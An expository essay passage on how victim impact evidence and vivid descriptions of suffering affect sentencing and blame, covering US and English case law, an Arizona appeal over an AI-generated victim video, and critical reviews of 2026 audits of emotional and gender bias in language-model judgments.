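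Two years later, in *South Carolina v. Gathers* (1989), the Court extended the ban to prosecutors' arguments. The victim, Richard Haynes, was an unemployed man with a mental disability who called himself a minister and carried religious papers and a voter registration card. The prosecutor read one of his prayers to the jury and said the card showed that Haynes believed in his community. Justice William Brennan, writing for five justices, found this irrelevant to the circumstances of the crime, since nothing suggested that Demetrius Gathers had read the papers before he killed Haynes. Justice Byron White, who had dissented in *Booth*, supplied the fifth vote only because *Booth* was still the law.

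### Why the Court changed its mind

White's dissent in *Booth* contained the argument that eventually won. He imagined two drivers who recklessly run the same stoplight, only one of whom hits and kills a pedestrian. Most people think that driver deserves significantly more punishment, though both drove equally badly and neither intended harm. White saw no reason why unintended harm should count toward a driver's punishment but not a murderer's.

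In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), six U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that a jury deciding whether to impose a death sentence may consider how the murder affected the victim's family. Pervis Payne had stabbed Charisse Christopher and her two-year-old daughter to death and nearly killed her three-year-old son, Nicholas. At sentencing, Payne's parents, his girlfriend and a psychologist spoke about his kindness, good manners and low IQ. The prosecution asked its witness, Nicholas's grandmother, one question, and she described how the boy missed his mother and sister.

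In his majority opinion, Chief Justice William Rehnquist defended her testimony partly as information about the harm the crime caused. He borrowed an example from Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in *Booth*. A bank robber who shoots a guard dead can be executed, but not if his gun misfires, although his moral guilt is "identical" in both cases. Criminal law has long graded offences by their results as well as by the offender's state of mind. Rehnquist also thought *Booth* had made the hearing one-sided, because the defence could present almost anything in the murderer's favour while the State could say little about the people he killed.

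Rehnquist denied that the evidence invites jurors to rank victims by their worth. He wrote that it was meant to show each victim's "uniqueness as an individual human being". He gave the example of Haynes, who he said was still a murdered human being even though many people would not have considered him a significant contributor to society.

Rehnquist concludes that a State may want jurors to have evidence of specific harm so that they can assess "the defendant's moral culpability and blameworthiness". The bank robber example doesn't support that conclusion. It works only because the two robbers are equally to blame, yet the law punishes them differently. That is a reason to count harm when setting a penalty, but it doesn't show that harm measures blame, and if anything it suggests that harm doesn't.

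The facts also made *Payne* an easier case than *Booth*. Payne had stabbed Nicholas in the same room as the boy's mother and sister, and the jury had convicted Payne of that assault too. Tennessee's highest court thought the boy's condition was plainly relevant to Payne's blameworthiness. That view is more plausible for a child the defendant attacked than for a victim's relative he had never heard of.

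The majority in *Payne* did not decide whether relatives may recommend a sentence, because the grandmother had not recommended one. Oklahoma's courts assumed that *Payne* had overruled all of *Booth*, and in Shaun Bosse's trial for murdering a woman and her two children, prosecutors asked three relatives what sentence they wanted. All three recommended death. In *Bosse v. Oklahoma* (2016), the Supreme Court set aside the Oklahoma appeals court's decision because *Payne* had not overruled *Booth*'s ban on relatives' opinions about the crime, the defendant and the appropriate sentence, and only the Supreme Court can overrule its own precedents. The Court said that the ban was still in force, but did not say that it was right. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Victims' Families*, relatives usually describe how the crime has affected their lives, and prosecutors may not present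 evidence that the family wants a death sentence.

A daughter may tell the jury that she cannot sleep, but not that the man who killed her parents should be sentenced to death. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to inform jurors, but those who have just seen her cry can probably still guess what sentence she wants.

### Unfair prejudice

*Payne* left one general limit on victim impact evidence. If the evidence is "so unduly prejudicial that it renders the trial fundamentally unfair", the defendant can seek relief under the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids States to take life or liberty without a fair procedure. An appeals court normally applies this limit after the trial, asking whether the evidence made the whole trial unfair, which is hard to prove. In *Kelly v. California* (2008), the Supreme Court declined to review a death sentence imposed after jurors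 watched a twenty-minute video of the victim's life, narrated by her mother and set to music by Enya. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that the video added nothing relevant and invited a verdict based on sentiment.

Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence works earlier and on individual pieces of evidence. A judge first asks whether the item is relevant, meaning that it makes some fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The judge then considers how much it proves and compares that with several dangers, including unfair prejudice, confusion and wasted time. The judge may exclude the item only if the dangers "substantially" outweigh its probative value, so close calls go in favour of admission. (A footnote in *Booth* puts the balance the other way round, with evidence admissible when its value outweighs its prejudicial effect.)

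The committee that drafted the rule defined unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", commonly an emotional one. Damaging one side's case does not by itself make evidence unfairly prejudicial, since all useful evidence does that.

Judges also have to consider whether plainer evidence would prove the same point. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), a man charged with possessing a gun as a convicted felon offered to admit that he had a felony conviction. Prosecutors insisted on showing the jury that it was for a violent assault. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have required prosecutors to accept the admission, because it proved all they needed about his record without suggesting that he was a violent man. But the Court also recognised that prosecutors are usually entitled to prove their case in full and vivid detail, since a list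 of bare admissions does not help jurors understand what happened.

Suppose a jury has to decide whether Ruth Keller's landlord was negligent. Her pounding head might help show when the gas built up, and it would matter much more if she had called the landlord about it. Her fear that her son would find her body proves nothing about the repair, so it is irrelevant and the judge doesn't need to weigh it against the risk of prejudice. If the same jury also sets damages, the fear becomes relevant to the amount. The judge can then tell jurors to consider it only for that purpose, or hold separate trials on liability and damages.

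Texas has a similar rule, and its highest criminal court used it in *Salazar v. State* (2002) to reject a seventeen-minute montage of about 140 photographs of a murdered man, set to music that ended with a Celine Dion song. Nearly half the pictures showed him as a baby or a small child. The court objected that the defendant had killed an adult, so the childhood pictures showed little about the loss his death had caused and could make jurors feel that they were punishing the murder of a child. Jurors in *Kelly* saw a similar montage and the sentence was upheld, so the outcome seems to depend a good deal on the court.

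Rule 403 has two gaps that matter for an LLM judge. First, apart from the rules on privilege, the federal evidence rules do not apply at ordinary sentencing hearings, although the federal death penalty statute has its own balancing test, which omits the word "substantially". Second, the rule assumes that one person screens the evidence and someone else decides the case. In a trial without a jury, the judge who excludes a prejudicial photograph has already seen it. In *Gulf States Utilities v. Ecodyne* (1981), a federal appeals court called excluding evidence for unfair prejudice in such trials "a useless procedure", reasoning that a judge can set improper inferences aside. The experiments on real judges suggest that the court was too confident. A model that receives a whole case file in one prompt also sees the prejudicial material, unless someone edits the file first.

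### England and Wales

English courts cannot impose the death penalty, and judges or magistrates choose the sentence. Since 2001, victims have been able to make a victim personal statement describing how a crime affected them. The courts' Criminal Practice Directions treat it as evidence. It must be in the form of a witness statement or an expert's report, the defence must receive it before sentencing, and the person who made it may be cross-examined. These rules partly address Powell's complaint that the defence cannot test such accounts, although few barristers would want to cross-examine a grieving parent.

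The directions tell judges to ignore a victim's opinion about the sentence and not to assume anything about the effects of a crime without evidence, except for what they can properly infer from the offence and its circumstances. The second rule addresses what Nadler and Rose's mock jurors did when they imagined a distressed victim although nobody had described one.

In *R v Perks* (2000), the Court of Appeal allowed a victim's forgiveness to count in the offender's favour where it is evidence that the victim has suffered much less than most people would. It also allowed a lighter sentence where a heavy one would itself add to the victim's distress. In both situations the judge is responding to harm, not to the victim's wishes.

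The Sentencing Act 2020 requires courts to consider the offender's culpability and the harm that the offence caused, was meant to cause or might foreseeably have caused. For many offences, the official guidelines have the judge choose a category for each, then use a grid to find the starting point for the sentence. A victim's depression can put the case in a higher harm category without making the offender any more culpable. American law reaches a similar result in places, but *Payne* does not clearly distinguish culpability from harm, whereas the English grid requires judges to record them separately.

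### An AI video of the victim

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old US Army veteran, during a confrontation at a red light in Arizona. The first jury found him guilty, but the court vacated the verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted him of manslaughter, which the docket for the Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* (2026) lists as reckless manslaughter.

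Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had trouble writing her own statement for the sentencing. She told NPR that she kept hearing what her brother would have said (Michigan Public, 2025), so she wrote a speech for him and used AI to make a video in which he appeared to deliver it. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that nearly 50 people also submitted written statements and 10 spoke at the hearing on 1 May 2025.

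Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), a blog report that quotes the appeals court's opinion at length, describes the video the judge saw. The figure on screen said it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI", and real footage of him appeared between the AI segments. The figure told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives," and said the two men could have been friends in another life. The legal commentary site Balls & Strikes remarked that lines like these would be a good starting point for designing a perfectly magnanimous victim.

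The judge, Todd Lang, said, "I loved that AI." He called the forgiveness genuine and said he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. Pelkey's relatives, speaking for themselves, had asked for the maximum, according to CBS News. Lang then imposed 10.5 years for manslaughter, more than the 9 years prosecutors had requested and the 7 the defence had requested. The 10.5-year sentence was the standard term for the offence and the longest Lang could impose, because the State had not alleged any aggravating factors.

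Oddly, Lang imposed the longest term available to him, 10.5 years, after a plea for forgiveness. The video therefore cannot have shortened the term. It may have made Pelkey's death seem a greater loss, and this may have outweighed the forgiving words, or Lang may have chosen the same term without it. We can't tell which explanation is right because the hearing can't be repeated without the video.

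Horcasitas's lawyer had not objected at the time, so on appeal he had to show fundamental error, a mistake serious enough to make the proceeding unfair. He argued that a lifelike recreation gave invented words undeserved authority and "undue emotional weight". The State replied that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things. It also matched something Pelkey had written, which his brother read out in court. The State and the victims' lawyers also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from others shown at sentencings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

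On 30 September 2026 the appeals court upheld the conviction, vacated the manslaughter sentence and ordered a new sentencing. It mainly compared the case with *State v. Rose*, a 2013 Arizona Supreme Court decision about a man sentenced to death for murdering a police officer. The prosecution had shown photographs of the officer's children at his grave. The court in *Rose* thought these came close to the line but let the sentence stand. "The AI video crossed that line," the appeals court wrote, because the video, unlike the photographs, showed something that had never happened. Bot Mutiny quotes the court's objection that the video also "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what the victim himself thought. Labelling the video as AI did not resolve this objection, since the figure in it also claimed to be "a true representation" of Pelkey.

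The court's reasons, as quoted, are mostly about reliability, although Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, presents the decision as a ruling about undue emotional weight, a phrase that came from Horcasitas's argument. The lawyer Evan Brown also reads the decision as mostly about reliability in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (2026). Brown considers the genuine footage permissible and faults the presentation of the sister's imagined statements as the victim's. Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read the same words herself at the new hearing, before the same judge. If she does, the judge will hear most of the emotional content again, this time correctly attributed to her. By early October 2026 the hearing had no firm date.

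*Horcasitas* therefore sets no limit on vivid description as such, and it is poor evidence that sympathy for a victim leads to harsher sentences. The decision-maker was human, the message was forgiving, and the jury had already found Horcasitas at fault. The case does show how much an appeal can depend on a judge's frankness. The court admitted that the record did not show precisely how the video had affected the sentence, but found "no question it played a role" because Lang had praised it aloud. If he had felt the same but said nothing, Horcasitas would have had much less to support an appeal. Wales complains that one soundbite misrepresents Lang, who she says spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once. According to Bot Mutiny, the excerpt in the opinion shows him referring to it several times.

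### Harm, eloquence and social worth

The case for hearing from victims starts with the information they give the sentencer. Paul Cassell, a law professor and former federal judge, defended the use of AI statements in a May 2025 essay, reposted as Libertarian Guide's *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing*. He relies on Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's view in *Payne* that relatives may offer "a quick glimpse of the life" that the defendant chose to end. On this view, a dry summary such as "the victim died" is not neutral, because it leaves out part of what the offender did that the family could describe.

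In a 2009 article, *In Defense of Victim Impact Statements*, Cassell also argued that speaking can help victims recover, that it can help offenders understand what they have done, and that it makes sentencing look fairer. These are real benefits, but none of them requires the statement to affect the sentence. Most would remain if the victim spoke after the judge had set the term. Only the argument that statements give the judge information is a reason to change the penalty.

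Susan Bandes, a law professor who studies emotion in law, made the opposing case in *Empathy, Narrative, and Victim Impact Statements* (1996). She asks which emotions a particular story produces and how they affect the decision, rather than seeking to remove emotion from courtrooms, which she thinks is impossible. In capital sentencing, she argues, victim impact statements tend to encourage hatred and a desire for vengeance, and they make it harder for jurors to hear the defendant's story. Jurors also sympathise more readily with victims who resemble them or whom they consider respectable, so the statements can honour some victims more than others, even though they are meant to honour all of them.

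Bandes's argument about social worth is stronger than Rehnquist's. Rehnquist described the evidence's purpose, but jurors may use it differently. Greene's mock jurors considered the murder of a "respectable" victim a more serious crime, which is the comparison Rehnquist said the evidence was not meant to encourage. His point about balance is also weaker than it looks. The defendant's character bears on what the defendant deserves, but as Stevens replied in dissent in *Payne*, the victim is not on trial, so the victim's character can neither aggravate nor excuse the crime.

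On harm, though, the rule in *Booth* is too strict. Few people would give the same sentence for reckless driving whether or not somebody died, and Powell himself accepted that the full range of foreseeable consequences may count outside capital cases. A sentencer who has to weigh lasting psychological injury needs some account of it, usually from the injured person in their own words.

Neither Rehnquist nor his opponents claimed that a killer deserves more punishment because the victim's daughter speaks well. The remaining dispute is over whether people can take in the harm a moving account describes without also responding to how well the speaker describes it, and legal argument can't settle that.

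### What a judge may use the suffering for

The cases suggest a standard that would suit any kind of judge. A detail about suffering may influence a decision if it is reliable and helps answer the question being decided, but it should carry no more weight than the fact it conveys.

Almost nothing in the vivid account of Ruth Keller is relevant to the landlord's fault, because her thoughts that night came after his decisions. Even if Rehnquist's reasoning in *Payne* was entirely right, it would not justify giving the added details weight, because they include no further physical injury for which to hold the landlord accountable.

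A small change in the facts can make the same detail relevant. If Ruth had rung the landlord on Monday to say that the heater was giving her headaches, or that she was terrified to sleep in the flat, her headaches or terror would be evidence that the landlord had been warned. Such details would count because the landlord knew about them, which is the exception Powell conceded in *Booth*, and they would count equally however plainly they were described. A judge who blamed the landlord more only when the warning was described movingly would still be making a mistake.

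Where the law compensates distress, a higher award after the vivid version is justified if it reflects distress that the plain version left out, rather than the quality of the writing. Many legal systems also hold a wrongdoer liable for the full injury to an unusually fragile victim, even if nobody could have foreseen how severe it would be.

Punishment falls between the two. If the landlord's delay were a crime, many courts could treat serious psychological harm as a reason for a heavier sentence. A night of fear would probably count too, though less than lasting trauma. How much it counts depends on the jurisdiction. Two judges who read the vivid version could give different sentences and both be following the law.

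If a test shows that an LLM judge awards Ruth more money, or recommends a longer sentence, after reading about her terror, the change may be a defensible response to harm. Harm to Ruth doesn't justify raising the landlord's fault from "medium" to "high" when the description adds no new fact about what the landlord knew or did.

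## How models respond to named victims and described suffering

Two audits from spring 2026 varied the description of a victim and recorded how language models responded. On average, the models gave slightly more money to a named child than to a population in need. They also became somewhat more willing to break a moral rule when the text described the suffering that breaking it would relieve. The models differed so much that these averages describe few of them well. Neither audit measured how much blame the models assigned.

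### Five dollars for a child or a famine

In *Narrative over Numbers* (2026), Raiyan ran a version of the Rokia experiment on 16 models from nine developers, using texts adapted from *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), in which Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported the original. The prompt told each model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could give any whole number of dollars to the charity Save the Children. The prompt then either described a named child, such as Rokia, as desperately poor and at risk of starvation, or gave figures for hunger in four African countries, including more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi.

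Over 3,726 trials, the models gave an average of $4.06 after reading about a named child and $3.79 after reading the statistics. The difference is 27 cents, or roughly 5% of the budget. The effect size (d = 0.22) is about twice the 0.10 that Lee and Feeley found in people.

The 27-cent gap is only approximate. Raiyan repeated the same comparison as a baseline in three later experiments and found gaps of 16, 17 and 36 cents. Raiyan also split the first experiment's results by temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Named children received $3.62 at temperature zero and $3.52 at the higher setting. Both figures are below $4.06, so they cannot average to it, and Raiyan does not explain the mismatch.

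The comparison with people is also rough, because d divides the effect by the spread in responses, and that spread has different sources. Among human donors, it comes from differences between individuals. In Raiyan's data, it comes from differences between 16 models and between repeated answers from the same model. A larger d for models therefore doesn't show that identifying a victim affects them twice as much as it affects people.

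The two texts also differ in more than whether the victim has a name. The text about Rokia promises that the money will go to her and that her life will be "changed for the better", while the statistics promise nothing. A careful donor might prefer Rokia simply because her text says what the gift will achieve. (Small and colleagues' human participants read the same promise, so the original experiment has this problem as well.)

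In some trials the prompt also told the model that it was taking part in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would". A model that follows this instruction may be predicting what a human participant would give. Instructions of this kind can greatly affect a model's answers. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model divided money with another player. The model gave away 22.1% on average when the prompt described a selfish decision-maker and 49.1% when the prompt described a generous one, with all other wording the same.

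### How five cents becomes a d of 0.30

The results for individual models range from a strong preference for the named child to a clear preference for the statistics. Seven of the 16 models illustrate this range and how poorly the effect size d corresponds to the amounts of money.

| Model | Named child | Statistics | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | +$1.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | +$1.60 | 1.55 |
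| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | +$0.99 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | +$0.86 | 0.47 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | $5.00 | $4.90 | +$0.10 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gave a named child about five cents less, on average, than it gave in response to statistics. This gap produces a d of −0.30, which suggests a modest preference for the statistics, only because Claude's donations varied so little. The published figures fit a pattern in which Claude gave $3 in 127 of its 130 trials and gave a named child $2 in the other three. The spread would then be about 15 cents, and dividing a gap of just under five cents by 15 gives roughly 0.3. IBM's Granite has a d of the same size in the other direction, from a gap about twice as large.

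Claude gave all three of its $2 answers at temperature zero, where answers barely vary. Raiyan used five versions of each text, with different children or different wording, and ran each version three times at that temperature, so the three $2 answers are probably repeats of one answer to one child's story. Raiyan suggests that the result reflects training that favours "utilitarian fairness", but these answers are weak evidence for that.

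This problem probably affects many models besides Claude. For nearly every model, the average donation at each temperature is a multiple of 20 cents, as would happen with five texts if the model gave each text the same answer on every repeat. The repeats would then add almost no information, and a model's result would depend on about five answers for named children and five for statistics.

The results at the two extremes of the range are also unstable. Kimi K2.5 completed only 35 trials, and its gap was 17 cents at temperature zero and $2 at the higher setting. GPT-5.2 gave the named child 40 cents more at temperature zero but a dollar less at the higher setting. GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, changed in the opposite direction, giving the named child less at temperature zero and more at the higher setting. A report of only one temperature could therefore have described GPT-5.2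 as biased towards named victims or against them, depending on the temperature chosen.

Raiyan uses the two Llama models to argue that training makes the effect stronger. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on following instructions and on human preferences between answers. The d nearly triples, from 0.47 in the base model to 1.38 in the tuned one, but the gap in dollars rises only from 86 to 99 cents. Most of the increase in d comes from the tuned model's answers varying less, since it gave $5 to the named child every time.

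That $5 was the most a model could give, so the tuned Llama might have given the named child much more with a larger budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller tuned Llama gave $5 in every trial, whoever the victim was. Raiyan rightly avoids calling this evidence of no bias, because the limit could have hidden a preference. Excluding those two models raises the pooled d from 0.22 to 0.27.

The smaller Llama pair can't settle the question about training because its base model often failed to answer in the required format. Even a comparison without this problem would leave the cause uncertain since, as Raiyan notes, base and tuned models can differ in their data and other respects as well as in training on human preferences.

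A scale with four labels, such as "no, low, medium or high" blame for the landlord, has the same weakness. A model that already rates his blame "high" on the plain heater text can't rate it higher after reading about Ruth Keller's terror.

### Adding a name, then a story

Raiyan also tried to find out which details matter, using a scale with six steps. The texts asked for money towards a sick child's medical treatment and added one detail at a time:

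1. a person or child in need, with no other description
2. age (seven)
3. sex (a girl)
4. name (Rokia)
5. home (Bamako, Mali)
6. a full story about her life.

Giving the victim's age alone raised donations by 38 cents, the largest increase anywhere on the scale. Donations then fell as the texts added her sex, name and home, reaching a low of $3.27. The full story raised them to $3.62. If models simply responded to identification, donations would have risen at each step.

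Raiyan calls the dip "demographic detail fatigue" and suggests that a list of attributes makes a child look like a data point. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment did not test why donations fell. Adding a name did not raise donations when the age and sex were already given. This suggests that changing "the tenant" to "Ruth Keller" would do little by itself.

The 38 cents for age is not clearly an effect of identification either. Raiyan acknowledges that a seven-year-old, and perhaps a girl, may seem more vulnerable, so the scale mixes identification with vulnerability. The main text gives the first step as "A person in need", while the appendix gives it as "a child". If the models read "a person", the problem is worse, because the second step turned someone who could have been an adult into a small child.

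A companion experiment is closer to the heater pair because both of its texts can describe a single victim with the same illness. In the plain version, an unnamed child at a medical centre may die of severe malnutrition and a treatable illness. In the full version, the child is named Rokia, has large brown eyes and two small braids, and used to help her mother carry water from the village well. The full version raised the average donation from $3.33 to $3.59.

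Most of the details added in the full version are vivid in the sense used here, but one, Rokia's weight of only 28 pounds, instead shows how ill she is. The plain version mentions severe malnutrition without giving a weight, so readers could have imagined a milder case. The 26-cent increase could come from vivid details such as the braids, from the weight, or from both.

Severity is an even bigger confound in an experiment on where the victim lived. Models gave between $1.00 and $1.20 more when shown a child's full story than when shown statistics, several times the gap in the first experiment. But each named child was in danger of dying without treatment, while the statistics mostly described poverty, hunger and poor access to healthcare across a region.

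After many of these decisions, the models rated their own distress and sympathy. Raiyan calculated that these ratings mediated about a third of the effect of identification, mostly through distress. But the required format put the donation before the ratings, so a model may have partly chosen its ratings to match the donation it had already written. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that anything like distress caused the donation.

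### One victim or three million

People often don't give more when more people need help, and sometimes they give less. Raiyan tested this by varying the number of hungry children in six steps, from one child to three million. The average donation fell by about 28%, from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million. Comparisons such as "enough to fill a large football stadium" raised donations for the largest groups but didn't eliminate the decline.

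Raiyan argues that a rational donor would give more as the number of hungry children rises. This is doubtful when the most anyone can give is $5. Five dollars buys about the same amount of food whether one child is hungry or three million are, so giving the same amount each time would be reasonable. Giving less to the larger group is harder to justify, unless the donor thinks a small gift will do more for one child.

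The text about one child gave her name, Amara, and her age, six, while the text about 100,000 children named nobody. Some of the decline in donations may therefore be another effect of describing a particular child, rather than of the number. The number of children explained only about 6% of the variation in donations, and none of it for Granite and one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The companion experiment with Rokia described larger groups in detail. Eight sick children, each with a name and a few lines of description, received $3.59 between them, and one child with a full story received $3.60. Detail raised donations more for the group than for the single child, the opposite of the usual finding in people. A model that responds strongly to description may therefore also do so when there are several victims.

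### Generosity without a wrongdoer

None of these texts identifies a wrongdoer, even though the first experiment mentions drought in Zambia and Angolans forced from their homes. The donations can therefore show that describing a victim changes what a model offers her, but not how the model would judge a wrongdoer such as a landlord.

If a story makes a model treat a victim's need as more urgent, the same response might also affect how the model reads the evidence against whoever harmed her, as Alicke proposed for people. But a model could also award Ruth more money without judging the landlord any more at fault. Of the five verdicts on the landlord, compensation is the most like a donation, but a court would still be deciding what someone else owes her.

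Raiyan's main contrast, like the one in the original Rokia experiment, is also larger than the contrast in the heater pair. The comparison between an unnamed sick child and Rokia is a better guide to the heater pair, and it shows a small difference of 26 cents on a five-dollar scale. A model's answer also depends on what the prompt asks it to reason about first, and that result belongs with the methods for reducing the effect.

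### Screams on the recording

The second audit added vivid suffering to cases without changing the number of victims. In *Between Rules and Reality*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) built a dataset called Contextual MoralChoice from dilemmas that Nino Scherrer and colleagues published in 2023. Each dilemma offers two actions, exactly one of which breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law". Sauter and Schirmer used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write new versions, then reviewed them by hand. Of these versions, 138 add a vivid account of suffering. Others state the benefits of breaking the rule, or make the person who would benefit a friend or relative.

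In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The vivid version adds "their terrified screams and desperate pleas for help breaking through the recording". The model must choose to kill the leader or refuse, and these two choices are worded the same in both versions.

Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models in November 2025. They asked about each version in three formats, with the two actions in either order, and repeated each combination ten times. That makes 60 answers per version. The share of answers that choose to break the rule gives an estimate of how likely the model is to do so, and the measure of interest is the change in that probability:

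> shift = P(break the rule | vivid version) − P(break the rule | plain version)

If a model chooses to kill the gang leader in 18 of 60 answers to the plain version and 24 of 60 answers to the vivid one, the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.40. The shift is 0.10, or ten percentage points. A negative shift means that the vivid description made the model less likely to choose killing. A model's overall score is its average shift across all the dilemmas.

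This measure avoids much of the trouble with d because it doesn't divide by the spread. Five percentage points means the same thing for a model that rarely varies and for one that varies a lot. The measure still can't show an increase for a model that always breaks the rule in the plain version. Most models had plenty of room to increase, though, since 19 of the 22 had a probability below one half of breaking the rule in the typical plain dilemma.

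### How far the models moved

Vivid descriptions of suffering made rule-breaking more likely. On the 108 dilemmas that had all three kinds of variation, the average increase was 5.8 percentage points for the 15 openly available models and 7.7 for the seven closed ones, which companies offer only through their own services. The average across all the models was about six points. Spelling out the benefits had a larger effect, 11.1 points for the open models and 9.1 for the closed ones.

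OpenAI's models shifted most on average after reading about suffering (0.082), followed by Anthropic's (0.072), while Meta's shifted least (0.040). Models also differed within each company. GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model tested, shifted by only 0.037, less than half the company's average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unusual in responding more to suffering and personal relationships than to explicit benefits. Among the open models, those with more than ten billion parameters shifted about twice as much as smaller ones.

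Sauter and Schirmer turned off step-by-step reasoning for the main test, then turned it on for two models as a check. With reasoning on, the emotional shift fell from 0.037 to 0.031 in GPT-5.1 and from 0.068 to 0.063 in Qwen3-8B. Two models are too few for a general conclusion, but their response to suffering did not come only from answering without reasoning.

Even when the average shift is small, a model may reverse its choice on some dilemmas. Reversals were more common in models that were close to undecided on many of the plain dilemmas, where a small shift is enough to change the preferred action. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were exceptions. They usually had a firm preference in the plain version but still often reversed it when the text described suffering or spelled out benefits. In Raiyan's audit, DeepSeek-V3 gave 71 cents more to named children than to victims described by statistics.

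People shifted in the same direction as the models. Sauter and Schirmer gave 132 volunteers 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person only one version of each. Describing suffering vividly raised the share who chose to break the rule by 0.105, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.18. That increase is larger than the models' average, but Sauter and Schirmer used fewer dilemmas in the survey and told people to follow their gut feeling. Most of the volunteers were European and under 35.

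The models' judgments did not usually shift on the same dilemmas as people's. For each model, Sauter and Schirmer correlated the size of its shifts with the size of the human shifts across the 20 dilemmas. The correlations ranged from −0.33 to 0.61. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 before chance is an unlikely explanation, and only two of the 22 models reached that level. On assisted dying, for example, describing a patient's agony shifted people's judgments but not those of most models. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that safety training made the models' answers on that subject resistant to change.

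Vividness may not explain all of the six-point difference. The vivid versions are about 12 words longer than the plain ones, and no version adds a similar amount of neutral text for comparison. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test how models respond to morally irrelevant changes. Some of the added clauses also contain new facts. For example, the recording in the hostage dilemma suggests that the hostages are alive and in immediate danger, which is a good reason to act quickly regardless of how their screams are described.

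### Whose suffering, and who caused it

Sauter and Schirmer always described the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve. The hostages' screams are a reason to kill the gang leader, so a model that responds to them becomes more permissive about killing. If the added clause had described the leader begging for his life, the model might have become less permissive. Sauter and Schirmer cite human research in which people stick more closely to the rule when the harm caused by an action is described vividly.

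The audit suggests that a vivid account of Ruth Keller's terror would make a model somewhat more likely to approve of a neighbour breaking down her door to carry her out. It gives no direct evidence about whether the same account would make the model judge the landlord more harshly for the delay that caused her suffering.

The form of the question also makes it harder to apply the audit's results to blame. Each dilemma addresses the model as "you" and asks what it would do next, whereas a judge of blame considers what somebody else has already done. Someone can think that killing the gang leader was wrong and still assign the killer little blame, because the hostages' danger partly excuses the killing. The audit records only the choice of action, so it can't separate judgments of wrongness from judgments of blame.

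The results do not show whether models assign more blame even to the gang leader. A model's greater willingness to kill him could reflect greater blame, but it could equally reflect a judgment that the hostages need help sooner, with no change in how much the model blames him. Asking the model to rate his blame in both versions would have distinguished these explanations.

One dilemma, which comes closer to a verdict against a wrongdoer, asks whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform to prevent harm. When the text mentioned "sleepless nights and anxiety", some models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series and Anthropic's Claude series went from never choosing the ban to always choosing it. A ban penalizes the user, so the description of suffering led to harsher treatment. But a moderator can ban someone to protect other users without blaming them more, and this was one striking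 case among 138.

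## How models' blame verdicts change with the victim and the emotional tone

Donation and dilemma tests show what a model would do for a victim. Five studies from 2026 come closer to measuring blame because they had models judge a person or an act. The models blamed people more often when the other party to a dispute was a woman, and they changed many verdicts when the same dispute was rewritten in another voice. Emotion words and induced anger also changed some verdicts. None of the five studies made a victim's suffering more vivid while keeping its severity fixed, so none directly shows whether describing Ruth Keller's terror would make a model blame her landlord more.

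### When the other party is a woman

People who post on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole describe a conflict they took part in and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, collected 11,270 posts that involved exactly one other party and on which at least 70% of readers' votes agreed. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, covering every combination of a male or female poster and a male or female other party. Four models then decided whether the poster was at fault in each version. (The title refers to people's tendency to rate women more favourably than men on social and moral qualities.)

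One poster refused to move near his partner's university because he doubted that the degree would justify the extra rent and student debt. All four models cleared him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. Llama called his decision "reasonable" in the boyfriend version but faulted him in the girlfriend version for putting his finances ahead of her education.

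All four models showed the same tendency across the whole set. These are the results for male posters:

| Model | Blamed, other party a man | Blamed, other party a woman | Odds ratio, all posts together | Odds ratio, within a post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 14% | 23% | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7% | 11% | 1.6 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 3% | 6% | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 20% | 30% | 1.7 | 2.7 |

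The odds of blame are the number of posters blamed divided by the number cleared. For GPT-5 mini they are 14 to 86, or 0.16, when the other party is a man, and 23 to 77, or 0.30, when she is a woman. Dividing 0.30 by 0.16 gives an odds ratio of about 1.8, which is a long way from the 9.2 that Sharma and colleagues report. Their figure comes from a regression that gives each post its own starting level of blame:

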